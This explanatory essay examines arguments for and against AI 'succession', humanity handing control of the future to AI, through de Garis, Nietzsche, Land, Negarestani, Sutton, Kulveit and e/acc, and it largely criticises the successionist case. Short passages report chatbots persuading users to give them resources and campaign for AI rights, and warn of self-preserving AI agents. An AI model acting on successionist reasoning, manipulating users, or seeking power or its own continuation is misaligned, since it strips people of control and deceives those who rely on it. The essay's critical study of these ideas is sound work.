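# Concern for weaker humans and the replacement of humanity by more capable successors

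## What is in dispute

In debates about artificial intelligence, succession means control of the future passing from humans to artificial minds. Humans might survive but no longer direct events, or they might die out. Some thinkers hold that humanity should welcome succession, or at least not resist it, and some of them consider it weakness to hold capable machines back to protect humans. Their opponents hold that human welfare and dignity must govern any transition to powerful AI, and that concern for the weak is a principle rather than a failing.

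People on both sides met in New York in September 2025 at an invitation-only symposium on creating a "Worthy Successor" to humanity. Brad Carson, a former member of the US Congress, argued there that AI should be a tool that serves human flourishing, and most of the audience disagreed. Sigal Samuel, who described the event in Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), remarked that Carson's wish would be normal to voice in most company. Today's General Counsel's *AI Experts Gather to Brainstorm Humanity's Future* (2025) reports that an earlier event of the same name drew about 100 people to a mansion overlooking the Golden Gate Bridge. Its host, the entrepreneur Daniel Faggella, argues that successors could realise far more value than humans can. The event's premise was that AI may become so superior, morally and intellectually, that it should guide the future of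 life on Earth.

Carson and his listeners disagreed about whether AI should be a tool for humans or a successor that inherits everything from them. He did not ask anyone to stop building it.

### Terms

Successionism, as the AI researcher Andrew Critch named it, is the view that succession is desirable, or that people should at least accept it and not resist. Whether someone is a successionist doesn't depend on how likely they think it is that machines will take over.

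In control succession, humans survive but no longer steer the future. In a mild version, a country could let AI systems administer the state while its citizens still choose how they live and the general direction of policy. An AI system that nobody could bribe might do the administrative work better than human officials. A much stronger version denies humans any say in where the world goes, and perhaps in how they live, on the grounds that machines would judge better.

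In experiential succession, artificial minds replace humans as the beings whose lives matter. Humans may be gone altogether, and those who favour this outcome think the resulting world could be better than ours. Their view assumes that machines can have experiences that are good or bad for them, because nothing would feel good or bad to anyone in a universe with only unconscious machines. Control succession does not require this assumption, since an unconscious machine could run a government.

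A person can accept control succession because he fears the loss of human life. Teslo (2026), *Handing over humanity*, opens with the remarks of one such person, an employee of a large AI laboratory whom Ruxandra Teslo met. He expected a hopefully benevolent AI to rule over people permanently. He did not prefer this, but he thought that nobody could now stop superintelligence and that rule by a machine was much better than everyone dying.

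In this dispute, humanism is the view that every human being's welfare and standing count fully, however weak or unaccomplished that person is. Protective concern is the wish to shield human beings, especially weaker ones, from harm or displacement by stronger agents. The view and the motive usually occur together, but a person can have either without the other. A father may want to protect his children from machines without believing that strangers count as much as his children do, and a humanist may think that the people in a particular case don't need protection.

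### The conflict claim

The charge that sets humanism against succession is that nobody can consistently hold both. Call this the conflict claim. Its reasoning runs in four steps:

1. A being's title to the future (to resources, power or survival) rises with its capability.
2. Some artificial successors will be far more capable than any human being.
3. So their title to the future outweighs ours.
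4. Humanism denies that a being's claim to protection shrinks with its capability.

Step 1, the ranking premise, yields step 3 when combined with step 2, but it conflicts with step 4. If a being's claim to survival rises with its capability, then the less capable of two beings has the weaker claim to be kept alive, which a humanist denies. Either step 1 or step 4 must therefore be rejected. The conflict doesn't depend on step 2, which only introduces the successors. It would arise between a strong human and a weak one even if nobody ever built a thinking machine.

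The contradiction depends on how much "title" covers. Humanists accept that capability should decide who flies an aeroplane without inferring that the pilot's life is worth more than a passenger's. A ranking premise confined to power, under which the most capable should make the decisions, is therefore compatible with step 4 as it stands, though it might still be false or dangerous to act on. The ranking premise contradicts step 4 only if capability also determines who gets to live and who gets the means of living.

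There is also a gap between the four steps and the conclusion people draw from them, that humanism is inconsistent with accepting succession. The steps show only that humanism is inconsistent with the ranking premise. The conclusion follows only if that premise is the sole reason anyone could have for accepting succession. There are three possible replies, and most positions in the dispute amount to one of them.

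A successionist can keep the ranking premise and reject the humanist premise as weakness. Someone who replies this way fully accepts the conflict claim, but must explain why concern for the weak is a fault and accept what the ranking implies when applied among human beings.

A humanist can instead reject the ranking premise. However capable the machines are, their capability then entitles them to nothing, so step 3 lacks support even if step 2 is true. Humanists disagree about what should replace capability as the basis of a claim. Some appeal to moral status, the degree to which a being's interests count in their own right, and argue that capability does not determine it. Others appeal to dignity, an unconditional worth that does not vary with a being's abilities. Still others rely on partiality, which means giving someone extra weight because of one's relation to them, not because they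 matter more in themselves. Any preference for humans invites the charge of speciesism, the fault of giving a being's interests more or less weight merely because of its species.

One can also defend succession without ranking anyone, by arguing that evolution leads to it, that artificial minds are our descendants, or that a future full of them would contain more of what is good. The last argument is about how well things could go, so it can be true even if nobody *deserves* the future more than anybody else. Teslo quotes another case from the blogger Scott Alexander. If people had satisfied themselves that a godlike AI was fully aligned (reliably pursuing what they intended), Alexander would "rather let it choose its own direction for itself and for humanity". He would give up control because he trusted the AI's goodwill towards people. A humanist can share that reason, though Teslo doubts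 that anyone could establish such goodwill beforehand. If even one of these defences works, the conflict claim fails as a general thesis. A humanist might still object to a particular succession because of what it does to people on the way.

### Cosmists and Terrans

The dispute is older than computers. In an 1863 letter to a New Zealand newspaper, Samuel Butler wrote that humans were creating their own successors and would one day be to machines what horses and dogs are to humans. He ended by calling for the destruction of every machine.

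*The Artilect War*, a paper by Hugo de Garis that condenses his 2005 book of the same name, is an early full statement of both sides. De Garis, a computer scientist then directing an artificial-brain project at Xiamen University in China, predicted that the question of whether to build "artilects", his word for godlike artificial intellects, would dominate the century's politics. He called those in favour Cosmists and those against Terrans.

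De Garis argued for step 2 with arithmetic. The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons with some 10⁴ connections each, and every connection signals at up to 10 bits per second, for a total of 10¹⁶ bits per second. A handheld device that stored one bit on each atom and switched it in a femtosecond (a quadrillionth of a second) would reach about 10⁴⁰, and a machine the size of an asteroid would reach 10⁵², which is 10³⁶ times the brain's rate. He expected storage at one bit per atom by about 2020, but no such handheld device exists. He conceded that processing speed is not intelligence, and that builders would first have to learn from neuroscience how brains produce intelligence.

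His Cosmists argue that human preoccupations look pathetic when a human life lasts 80 years and the universe is billions of years old, with a trillion trillion stars. Artilects, they say, could understand the cosmos and travel through it. Building them would also give scientists without a traditional faith something to revere, and would make humanity the stepping stone to a higher form of being. The Cosmists' other arguments are predictions that artilects will be built. They say that we will build them because curiosity is in our genes, that robots and artificial brains will be hard to halt once they are the world's largest industry, and that neither China nor the United States can risk letting the other get ahead in intelligent soldier robots. Even if these predictions are right, it remains open whether we should welcome artilects.

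The Terrans' main argument is that artilects might come to regard humans as pests and could easily wipe them out. Nobody could predict how artilects would behave, because engineers would evolve them rather than design them part by part. Terrans also feel horror at the thought of their children turning into something alien, and they call Cosmists selfish because a Cosmist who builds an artilect risks everyone else's life as well as his own. De Garis concluded that Terrans would have to strike before the artilects grew too strong, that Cosmists would see the attack coming, and that the war would kill billions. He got that figure by extrapolating from the death tolls of major wars since Napoleon's time, which is a weak basis for predicting any particular war.

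He added a third party, the Cyborgs, who want to become artilects by adding components to their own brains. Some of them hope this will end the dispute, because if everyone becomes an artilect, nobody is left to be exterminated. The Terrans are not persuaded, because an advanced Cyborg looks to them much like an artilect, and they count the Cyborgs among their enemies.

These lists match the conflict claim unevenly. The Cosmists come close to the ranking premise when they talk of pathetic human concerns and higher beings, but the Terrans barely address step 4. They want the species to survive, and de Garis describes them as willing to kill a few million Cosmists to save billions of people, a calculation about numbers that gives the weak no special standing. Only the complaint about selfishness resembles a humanist argument, because it objects to gambling with other people's lives. De Garis's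 war is between human ambition and human fear, and a Terran could fight in it while thinking that feeble or unaccomplished people count for very little.

At the end of his talks, de Garis asked the audience to vote on whether humanity should build artilects despite the risk that they might decide to wipe it out. The vote usually split around 50/50, and sometimes 60/40 or 40/60. These informal votes are no guide to public opinion, because the voters had chosen to attend and had just heard him speak. They were also voting on whether to accept a risk, so a person could vote yes in the hope that the artilects would leave for the stars and ignore us. De Garis reported that most people, himself included, were deeply torn.

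### Who holds successionist views now

Estimates of how many people hold such views depend on who is counted. Samuel, writing for Vox, defines AI successionists as people who regard AI as humanity's rightful heir and think it wrong to hold it back or even to align it with human values. In *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, Émile Torres (2026) objects that this label hides most of the phenomenon. Torres argues that many more people in Silicon Valley want posthumans to take over from the biological species but reject AI successionism, because they want those posthumans to be transformed versions of themselves, merged with machines or uploaded to computers. These people correspond to de Garis's Cyborgs, and Torres, like de Garis's Terrans, groups them with the AI successionists. Counting them makes the group much larger, though Torres attributes the view to some of them only by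 implication.

Besides Faggella, those who publicly hold this view include Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (training machines by reward), who regards succession as a further stage of evolution. Teslo cites an essay by Ginevra Davis, who proposes that creating our successors might itself fulfil humanity's purpose. Davis calls humans a "bootloader", the small program that starts a larger one, and Elon Musk has used the same image. Teslo writes that Musk first took an interest in AI to fight the successionism of the Google co-founder Larry Page, and he now seems to have accepted the idea.

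Beyond the named cases, the evidence is mostly hearsay. In *Jasmine Sun on what the people building AI really believe*, Qureshi presents the findings of Sun, a journalist who has gone to the industry's parties and conferences and interviewed AI builders off the record. Sun found a smaller group with "successionist-lite" views, meaning that they are indifferent to who runs things in the future or would prefer that AIs did. Her access is unusual, but outsiders cannot check these interviews, and "smaller" does not tell us how many people hold such views. In *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind*, Landymore relays a Wall Street Journal essay in which David Price called such people "cheerful apocalyptics". The headline claims more than the article, which describes some of them as fairly comfortable with the prospect, not as hoping for it.

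Two writers who have looked for successionists think there are few. Teslo, who had lived in San Francisco for three weeks when she wrote, had overheard people say that it would be acceptable for all humans to disappear if something better replaced them, but she did not find this view common. Shapiro, who used to hold it himself, describes its supporters as a small but growing group in *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor* (2026). *The Memetics of AI Successionism* suggests why the view might spread near AI laboratories. People who build a technology they believe is dangerous look for a story in which they are heroes and the future is good. Successionism is one such story, though it is less common than "it's better if the good guys develop AGI". This would explain why someone came to believe in succession, but it has no bearing on whether the belief is true.

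Acceptance of control succession seems to be much more widespread. Teslo calls it "handoverism", the view that humanity should survive but entrust its direction to AI, and she found it alarmingly often among people who want humanity to live. Many of them, like the laboratory employee, regard it as the least bad outcome available. In *Being Against Handoverism*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) writes that every other plan he knows of is at least as bad, except not building superintelligence. People in the industry dispute that there is a consensus for handoverism. Mowshowitz reports that Jan Leike, who works on alignment at Anthropic, disavows the view, and that the computer scientist Boaz Barak wants humans to keep control. He also cites an Axios report, based on unnamed sources, that people inside Anthropic commonly favour surrendering some decision-making power to superintelligent systems.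 He suspects that the executives who object to this view in the report speak largely for OpenAI, a competitor, so the report is poor evidence of what Anthropic's staff believe.

Opinion outside the industry has at least been polled properly. Teslo (2026), in *Building an unpopular world*, reports that the firm Blue Rose Research surveyed slightly more than 2,000 Americans and found that they did not consider Silicon Valley's visions of an AI utopia desirable. The even split that de Garis found in his lecture audiences seems unrepresentative by comparison, although he asked about taking a risk, while the poll asked about the hoped-for result.

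## The charge that protecting humans is weakness

Successionists who keep the ranking premise usually object that caring for the weak is itself a kind of weakness. Friedrich Nietzsche made this charge with contempt in the 1880s, and Richard Sutton makes a mild version of it when he advises people to meet AI with courage. The two mean different things by weakness, so evidence that proved one of them right might not support the other.

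### Four meanings of weakness

The charge may mean that the protector is afraid. Many people who call for a pause in AI development probably are, but fear is sometimes justified, as when a man runs out of a burning house. The charge holds only if the fear is greater than the danger warrants. Anyone who makes it therefore needs an estimate of the danger from AI, which cannot come from studying the people who are afraid.

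The charge may also mean that the protector is sentimental and cannot face a hard truth, like a family that refuses to hear a doctor's bad news. This is right only if such a truth exists, the protector has enough evidence to see it, and tender feeling stops them from accepting it. Successionists have proposed several candidates, for instance that humans have no special importance in the universe, or that machines will take over no matter what we do. Each needs its own argument, and until one succeeds, a person who disagrees is not avoiding a hard truth.

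The charge can also mean that protection harms the people it shelters. Parents who never let a child cross a road alone may end up with a teenager who can't. This is an empirical claim, and the evidence may support it in particular cases. But it assumes that the protected people would do better without protection, which requires them to survive. Competition with machines might toughen the people who survived it, but an experiential succession in which humans die out would leave no one to benefit. Some accusers avoid this difficulty by saying that protection harms something else, such as the species or "life" as a whole. They then have to show why individuals should suffer for its sake.

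Finally, the charge may mean that those who protect lose to those who don't. A company that tests its models for a year can lose its customers to one that tests for a week, and de Garis's Cosmists expected China and the United States to reason in the same way. This charge has force only if protecting people reduces speed or strength, rivals refuse the same restraint, and victory is worth having. Victory isn't worth having if it produces a machine that displaces the winner too. Where all three conditions hold, it is imprudent for one side to protect people on its own, but it doesn't follow that the winner deserves to win. A humanist could just as well conclude that protectors need more power and more allies.

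### Nietzsche's case against pity

The fullest statement of the charge is in Nietzsche's *The Antichrist*, a polemic against Christianity written in 1888. Nietzsche defines the good as whatever increases power in man, the bad as whatever comes from weakness, and happiness as the feeling that power is growing. From these definitions he draws the rule that the weak "shall perish" and that others should help them do so. He adds that active sympathy for the weak does more harm than any vice. The rule depends on the definitions, which he does not argue for, though he gives reasons against pity a few pages later.

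Nietzsche first claims that pity multiplies suffering. Someone who pities a sufferer suffers too and loses strength, so one misfortune drains many people. This is true of someone who feels pity but does not help. But a nurse who takes on a little distress while relieving a great deal of pain reduces the total amount of suffering. Nietzsche would reject this reply because he judges by power rather than pain. By that standard, however, spreading suffering is bad only where it makes people weaker, so he would have to show that nurses and their patients end up weaker than they would otherwise have been.

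Nietzsche next claims that pity preserves what is ripe for destruction. He says it works against natural selection by keeping alive those whom life has condemned, and that their presence makes life itself look gloomy. This is hard to reconcile with his earlier denial, in the same book, that evolution necessarily raises or strengthens anything, and with his description of the higher human types as lucky accidents. If selection doesn't produce great people, interfering with it need not prevent them. His better reason for thinking that pity harms the strong is that Christian morality teaches them to despise their own gifts. His example is Pascal, who blamed original sin for the corruption of his intellect when, in Nietzsche's view, Christianity had ruined it. Letting the sick die would not remedy this harm, because it comes from what gifted people are taught to believe.

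The third step is the most surprising for the present dispute. Nietzsche writes that pity "persuades to extinction". He has in mind Arthur Schopenhauer, who held that existence is mostly suffering and made compassion the basis of morality. Nietzsche thinks that someone who takes all the pain in the world to heart will end up wishing that the world did not exist, though he may call his wish God, Nirvana or salvation. Nietzsche offers this as a reason to reject pity, so he regards extinction as a disaster. His argument therefore counts against anyone who welcomes the end of humanity because human life contains so much misery and cruelty. On his account, such a person is still moved by pity and has followed it to its conclusion.

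Nietzsche also gives pity a discreditable origin. In the first essay of *On the Genealogy of Morality* (1887), he supposes that ruling classes first used "good" for themselves and "bad" for whatever was low or common. The people under them could not hit back, so they took revenge by calling the strong evil and their own helplessness good. He illustrates this with lambs that call birds of prey evil and conclude that whatever is least like a bird of prey must be good. He thinks it is natural for the lambs to resent the birds, but absurd to blame the strong for acting as the strong do. In *The Antichrist*, he applies the same idea to religion, saying that the weak call themselves "the good" and turn their masters' god into a devil.

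Nietzsche's lambs and birds of prey are a poor analogy for humans and superintelligent machines, because lambs have no say in whether birds of prey exist, while people are still deciding whether to build these machines and what they will be like. A lamb with that choice could decline to create birds of prey without believing anything about good and evil. Resentment also explains only why the weak would praise pity, not why a strong person with nothing to avenge looks after a sick child.

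### Whether Nietzsche would welcome machines

In *The Antichrist*, Nietzsche asks which type of man people should want and cultivate, and he says outright that he is not asking what will replace mankind in the order of living creatures. "Man is an end", he adds in H. L. Mencken's translation. The German word is *Ende*, a stopping point, so he means that he expects no further species, not that humans have the kind of worth Immanuel Kant had in mind when he called them ends in themselves. The higher type Nietzsche wants has already appeared many times, by accident, among human beings.

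Nietzsche would also have disliked the successionists' usual argument, that machines should inherit the world because they reason better than we do. He thought people overrated intelligence, a mistake he believed philosophers had been making since Socrates. Kaitlyn Creasy collects the evidence in *Nietzsche on the Re-naturalization of Humanity in Thus Spoke Zarathustra*. Nietzsche calls reason a small tool of the body and consciousness the poorest and most error-prone of our organs. Far more important to him is will to power, a striving to grow that he sees in every living thing. The overman, his name for the higher type, becomes possible only after human beings have relearned how to live by their instincts as animals do.

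Nietzsche was still no defender of humanity. Creasy shows that he rejected human exceptionalism, the belief that our higher faculties give us a special rank among living things, and in *The Antichrist* he calls man the sickliest of the animals. In the same passage he praises Descartes for describing animals as machines and finds it illogical to exempt human beings, so a humanist cannot rely on him for a deep distinction between organisms and machines. In *Thus Spoke Zarathustra*, Zarathustra says that what is great in man is that he is a bridge and not a goal. A successionist can fairly quote that line, but Zarathustra is calling for self-overcoming, in which a person masters what is petty and fearful in himself and creates new values, and an engineer can build a magnificent machine without changing himself in this way.

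Nietzsche's Zarathustra contrasts the overman with the "last man", who lives in comfort, takes no risks, and believes he has invented happiness. Successionists can use Nietzsche's contempt for this idle comfort against a humanity that keeps itself safe by stopping all dangerous progress. Their opponents can use it against control succession under benevolent machines. The second use seems closer to the original, since people who have handed over every serious task have little left to overcome.

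Scholars have mostly argued about a related question, whether Nietzsche was a forerunner of transhumanism, the movement to enhance human beings with technology. The American Scholar's *The End Is Only the Beginning* presents our enhanced descendants as "the supermen Nietzsche could only dream about" and cites Nick Bostrom, a leading philosopher of the movement, for a picture of their lives. But Bostrom had found only surface similarities in *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (2005), because Nietzsche hoped for the personal growth of exceptional individuals, whereas transhumanists rely on technology and care about everyone's welfare. Stefan Sorgner replied in *Nietzsche, the Overman, and Transhumanism* (2009) that the similarities are deep, since Nietzsche and the transhumanists both regard humanity as unfinished. Max More, one of the movement's founders, agreed in *The Overman in the Transhuman*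 (2010) and reported that Nietzsche had directly influenced his own thinking. Critics such as Michael Hauskeller answered that transhumanists keep the ordinary goals of health, long life and less suffering, which Nietzsche wanted people to question. *The Antichrist* supports the critics, because in it Nietzsche prefers "more power" to contentment. But even if Sorgner and More were right, that would not help the case for machine successors, because their overman is a transformed human being, much like de Garis's Cyborgs.

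Nicholas Low, a philosopher of religion at Harvard, uses Nietzsche to criticize one of his modern admirers, the investor Marc Andreessen. Andreessen's Techno-Optimist Manifesto called for "technological supermen", which Low reads as a fantasy of mastery over nature and life. Nietzsche thought that the wish for total control expressed revenge against whatever hurts and frightens us, so on this reading the desire to conquer everything comes from fear. Low still wants people to pursue the superhuman, but with more humility. He does not want them to return to being merely human, because he thinks "the human" has always been a shifting category that left some people out. Andreessen uses the language of strength but is not a successionist, since he insists that the machines work for us.

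### Land's harsher version and Negarestani's reply

The English philosopher Nick Land drew the conclusion that Nietzsche avoided. In the 1990s he helped found the Cybernetic Culture Research Unit at the University of Warwick, a group that mixed philosophy with fiction and early internet culture. He wrote at the time, "Nothing human makes it out of the near-future". D'Ancona's *Nick Land, the dark magus of AI* introduces him with this line. Palladium's *Make Yourself Human Again* (2023) traces it to Land's essay *Meltdown* and remarks that he embraces human extinction where others avoid the subject.

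Vincent Lê, who has written a book on Land, argues in QOSHE's *The no-human future* (2026) that Land kept one motive through all his changes of position: he wanted to break the human habit of believing that reality revolves around us. Around 1988 he hoped an insurrection against capitalism would do this, and by 1993 he thought capitalism's own technology would do it better. On this view, we die, none of our ideals survive us, and a superintelligence would show how limited our minds are. A former doctoral student recalls in Prospect that Land gave a talk about the Black Death from the rats' point of view. When an older professor asked how this related to human experience, Land said that human experience deserved about as much study as that of sea slugs.

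If the universe is indifferent to humans, it is equally indifferent to superintelligence, so its indifference gives machines no claim to the future. Nor does it make a life matter less to the person living it. Land's attack on human vanity defeats only one argument for protecting humans, the bad argument that the universe exists for our sake.

His second argument is directly about the weak. When he was at Warwick, the weak who held back the strong were chiefly institutions. The Prospect memoir lists government, universities and the established sciences. Later they were people. According to Kritik Bakış's *Silicon Valley's Favorite Doomsaying Philosopher*, Land's 2012 essay on the "Dark Enlightenment" treats politics as a constant transfer of resources from the productive to the unproductive. His blog post *Hell-Baked* is harsher. It takes up "social Darwinism", usually a term of abuse, and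 holds that everything of value was built in hell, meaning that health, beauty and intelligence exist only because nature culled whole populations without mercy. On this view, a society that protects its weak members is living off inherited qualities that it can no longer renew.

The premise overstates the role of culling, since selection has also favoured cooperation and care, and Darwin and T. H. Huxley both defended sympathy for the weak. The larger fault is the inference that a trait produced by culling can be maintained or improved only by culling. Vaccines, for example, now provide immunity without the deaths that plagues caused. Similarly, if machines come to surpass us, their abilities will have come from engineering and training, which do not require letting weaker humans die.

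Reza Negarestani, an Iranian philosopher whom Land once championed, attacks this pattern of reasoning in Triple Ampersand's *Rational Inhumanism Vs Landian Anti-Philosophy* (2025). His central claim is that a contest can settle who survives, but it takes a further argument to show that the survivor was right or deserved to survive. Land holds that an intelligence that improves itself will out-compete any that does not. Negarestani grants this for the sake of argument, but points out that it would only establish who wins. He also draws on a distinction from the philosophy of biology. A trait may be common among survivors because it accompanied another trait that helped them, so its presence doesn't show that the process selected *for* it. Anyone who claims that history selects for intelligence must therefore first explain what did the selecting and what would have happened otherwise.

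Land also argues that if getting everything we want requires an intelligence he calls Pythia, then what we really want is Pythia. Negarestani replies that he needs oxygen to write, but his aim is writing, not oxygen. This reply matters for control succession because even if people came to depend on AI for nearly everything they do, their dependence would not be evidence that they wanted AI to rule.

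His sharpest complaint is that Land treats objections as symptoms, the panic of primates who feel the future coming, and so never has to answer them. Dismissing objections this way is the charge of weakness in its purest form, and it also undermines whoever does it. If nothing an opponent says can count as a reason, then nothing said on Land's behalf can either, including "only time will tell".

In an earlier article that Negarestani discusses, Lê defends Land on this point, arguing that the reasons people exchange may reflect merely human limits and that superior intelligences might filter out our illusions better than any debate. The worry about human reasoning is fair, because whole communities have reasoned their way into error. But competition filters out whatever hinders survival, whether true or false, so a flattering falsehood that helps its believers multiply will survive.

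Compact's *The Dialectic of Dark Enlightenment* makes a different objection, that accelerationism (the wish to speed up technological change, of which Land is the best-known theorist) assumes a goal, fixed in advance, that justifies history in retrospect. Negarestani thinks Land doesn't need such a goal, only that a runaway process produces its own future and that we treat the product as the measure of what is real. If this reading is correct, Negarestani's objection still applies to Land but Compact's does not.

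For Negarestani, being human is a status that any agent can acquire if it can bind itself by norms and correct itself when others show it to be wrong, so he is not defending humans as a species. We would owe recognition to a machine that met these conditions and could not treat it as a tool. He rejects any power that nobody can question or correct, however intelligent it is. So one can oppose Land without pitying anyone. But infants and people with severe cognitive disabilities cannot bind themselves by norms, so a humanist needs another reason to protect them.

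The remaining part of Land's case is a forecast that those who protect the weak may lose. Negarestani concedes that no amount of thinking can master some historical processes, and his arguments about justification would not stop a ruthless competitor.

### Sutton on fear and courage

Sutton's language is much gentler, and he despises nobody. In the abstract of his talk *The future of AI*, he argues that the politics of AI parallels the politics of people, and that in both we should avoid "centralized control based on fear/safety" and seek decentralized cooperation. He adds that AI may be the inevitable next step in the development of the universe, in which case we should embrace it with "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure".

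BetaKit's *Richard Sutton warns against "centralized control" of AI regulation based on fear* reports a speech in Edmonton in which Sutton expanded on this argument. The controls he listed included open letters calling for a pause, efforts to align AI with people's goals, and limits on computing power. He said the arguments for them were "eerily similar" to those for controlling people through speech restrictions, tariffs and economic sanctions, and that fear drove both. Under decentralized cooperation, people or machines pursue different goals to their mutual benefit.

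People often take safety measures without being afraid, though the term "fear/safety" joins the two. An engineer can fit a relief valve to a boiler without being frightened of boilers. To show that AI safety measures come from excessive fear, Sutton would have to show that the danger is small. He has told BetaKit that the concerns of AI "doomers" are overblown, but Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who have also won the Turing Award, take the danger seriously. Bengio has warned that AI agents built to preserve themselves could be catastrophic. The three disagree about what machines will do, and comparing how fearful they are would not settle that. Sutton has fears of his own, such as that people will believe whatever a language model tells them, and these do not make him a coward.

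His political parallel has more substance. Governments have often frightened their citizens in order to control them, and a humanist has good reason to worry about a small group that commands all advanced AI in the name of safety. But cooperation for mutual benefit protects those who have something to offer. It works tolerably well among people because most of them are roughly equal in power. Where they aren't, courts and police restrain the strong, and these are forms of central control. Sutton admits that humans often "suck" at cooperating. If machines become vastly more capable than we are, they may gain little from trading with us, especially with the poorest and weakest. Sutton would need to explain why machines would keep cooperating with us once they could do without us.

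Even if something is inevitable, courage doesn't require us to embrace it. Death is inevitable, and a brave person may accept his own without welcoming it or hurrying other people towards theirs.

### Explaining beliefs by their motives

Nietzsche attributes pity to resentment, and Sutton attributes calls for safety to fear. Their opponents also explain successionism by the feelings behind it. Blaze Media suggests that Land's style turns the dread of replacement by machines into a detached pleasure. Jan Kulveit's *The Memetics of AI Successionism* suggests that succession lets AI builders see themselves as heroes. It bases this on a general theory that starts from predictive processing, the hypothesis that the brain constantly tries to reduce conflict between its expectations and what it perceives, and among its own models of the world. On this theory, an idea that removes such a conflict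 will tend to spread whether or not it is true.

Besides the builders' wish to be heroes, Kulveit identifies four sources of strain: grief at becoming obsolete, dread of a catastrophe that leaves nothing of value, the wish to be on the winning side, and the habit of expecting good from technology. Belief in a glorious succession relieves them all. He says this belief draws on ideas and attitudes that were already common, including contempt for humans as "dumb apes", the idea that AIs are our children, claims to know where history is going, and a celebration of the strong replacing the weak that he traces to Nietzsche and the Italian Futurists. He adds that AI systems may also spread mild versions of the belief, since a chatbot that claims to be conscious can win attention and resources from its users.

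Such explanations can discredit a person's testimony, but they don't refute the person's arguments. If the owner of a toll bridge declares it safe, travellers should give his word little weight because he has a motive to say so, but the bridge may still be sound, and an inspection would show it. Similarly, the conviction of people inside AI companies that succession would be good is weak evidence that it would be, and the alarm of people whose careers or friendships depend on alarm is weak evidence that it would be bad. Both groups' arguments have to be judged on their merits.

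Neither Sutton nor Kulveit gives much evidence that the motive he describes is at work. Sutton gives no sign of having found out why people signed the letters. Kulveit's long quotations from successionists establish what they believe but not what led them to believe it, and some of them may never have felt the dread that his theory requires. The theory also fits the other side, since a person can enjoy belonging to the few who see a catastrophe coming, or find relief in thinking that the outcome is out of his hands. People sometimes fear things only because they are strange, and an engineer may be hopeful because his tests went well, so fear isn't always a better guide to danger than comfort.

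Kulveit comes close to the fault that Negarestani finds in Land when he writes of "hosts" and "antibodies", as though his opponents had caught a disease. Unlike Land, he separates this diagnosis from the question of whether successionism is true. He says he is not asking that question, although he thinks successionism is false and dangerous, and he puts reasons against it in an appendix. One is that humans are nowhere near the limit of their wisdom and should improve themselves before deciding on any handover. A successionist can answer that machines are improving much faster than people. Another is that some possible succession might be good even if the likely ones are not. This is a difficulty for Sutton, who moves from the next step in the universe's development to the AI that companies are now building. Kulveit also warns against mistaking skill in persuasion for moral insight, since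 versions of ChatGPT have already persuaded users to give them resources and campaign for AI rights. None of these objections depends on successionists having bad motives.

In her Vox article on the New York symposium, Sigal Samuel reverses the accusation of weakness, arguing that the failure of nerve lies in following a script that the cosmos has supposedly written for us. She has a point, because people who say that the universe has already decided spare themselves the decision. But her remark about character, like Sutton's, doesn't show who is right about succession, because courage can help people act on wrong conclusions as well as right ones. Some successionists defend their view against their families, their colleagues and nearly everyone they meet, which takes nerve, and so does giving up a well-paid job at an AI company because the work seems too dangerous.

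## The appeal to evolution, inevitability and descent

Many successionists argue, without ever calling anyone weak, that life has always advanced by replacement, that machines will take over no matter what we do, or that the machines will be our children. A person can believe all three, as Sutton seems to, but the arguments have different premises, so each needs its own justification.

### The evolutionary argument

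In its usual form the argument runs:

1. Throughout history, less capable kinds of thing have given way to more capable ones.
2. Artificial minds are the next and more capable kind.
3. We ought to go along with this process because that is where it leads.
4. So human beings ought to give way to artificial minds.

Sutton starts the history at the beginning of the universe. In the interview *Richard Sutton* (2025), he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that dust gathered into stars, stars made planets, planets gave rise to life, and life is now producing designed things. Elsewhere he calls these the ages of particles, stars, replicators and design. Plants, animals and people are replicators, meaning they copy themselves without understanding how the copies work. We can have intelligent children, for example, while knowing very little about what makes them intelligent. Sutton expects that engineers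 who understand intelligence will be able to change it deliberately and quickly, and that AIs will then design further AIs without copying. He thinks we should be proud of bringing this about.

His own stages don't fit the first premise. Stars did not disappear when planets formed, and bacteria are still everywhere hundreds of millions of years after the first animals. Each stage added to what was there before, so anyone who extrapolates from the pattern should expect designed minds to exist alongside living things.

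AI also probably does not belong to an age of design as Sutton defines it. In the slides of an older talk, *Creating Human-level AI*, he favours "meta-design", in which engineers supply only general principles and leave the rest to computation and data. Developers have built their most capable systems roughly this way and, like parents with their children, they understand the results poorly.

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is an online movement whose members want technology and markets to develop as fast as possible. One of its founders, the physicist Guillaume Verdon, writes as Beff Jezos and bases his case on thermodynamics. *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (Jezos and bayeslord, 2022) starts from "dissipative adaptation", Jeremy England's idea that matter supplied with outside energy may rearrange itself to absorb more of that energy and give it off as heat. Living things are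 good at this and do more of it by multiplying. Intelligence helps them find new sources of energy, and capitalism, which Jezos and bayeslord regard as a form of intelligence, helps whole civilisations do the same. They conclude that the universe favours larger and smarter civilisations. They propose to follow this "will of the universe" and say they have no particular allegiance to biology.

The physics they cite is sound but doesn't support so much. The relevant theorem compares the probability of a microscopic process with the probability of the same process running backwards:

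P(forwards) / P(backwards) = e^(Q/kT)

Here Q is the heat that the process releases into its surroundings, T is their temperature, and k is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. If Q is ten times kT, the process is about 22,000 times as likely to run forwards as backwards. This helps explain why a bacterium that has split in two does not merge again. But comparing the likelihood of two *different* futures also requires knowing how much energy each one stores and how easily matter can reach it, so a future that gives off less heat may be the more likely one.

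Verdon and his co-author also switch measures when they move from physics to ethics. They say that matter turns free energy into entropy, but they want civilisation to turn free energy into "utility". The two are different, since an underground coal fire can produce entropy for decades without being of use to anyone.

They also argue, without relying on physics, that we would not exist if every species among our ancestors had feared branching off into something new. In a post on his blog, Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson similarly asks whether primates should have wanted to prevent human beings, if they had understood what was coming. He also asks whether foragers, who were egalitarian and had plenty of leisure, should have wanted to prevent farming, which brought hard work, war and slavery. When Hanson put versions of these questions to his Twitter followers, majorities of two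 to one thought that foragers and farmers would, by their own values, have wanted to stop the ages that followed them, while majorities thought that primates and people of the industrial age would not. He took the result as bad news for anyone who hopes for many future ages, since people may one day be able to coordinate to prevent them.

We can be glad that nobody stopped our ancestors from evolving into us, but that does not mean earlier creatures had a duty to allow it. A woman whose parents met in a refugee camp may be glad to be alive, but the war that drove them there was still a disaster. Her existence gives nobody a reason to start another war so that more people like her will be born.

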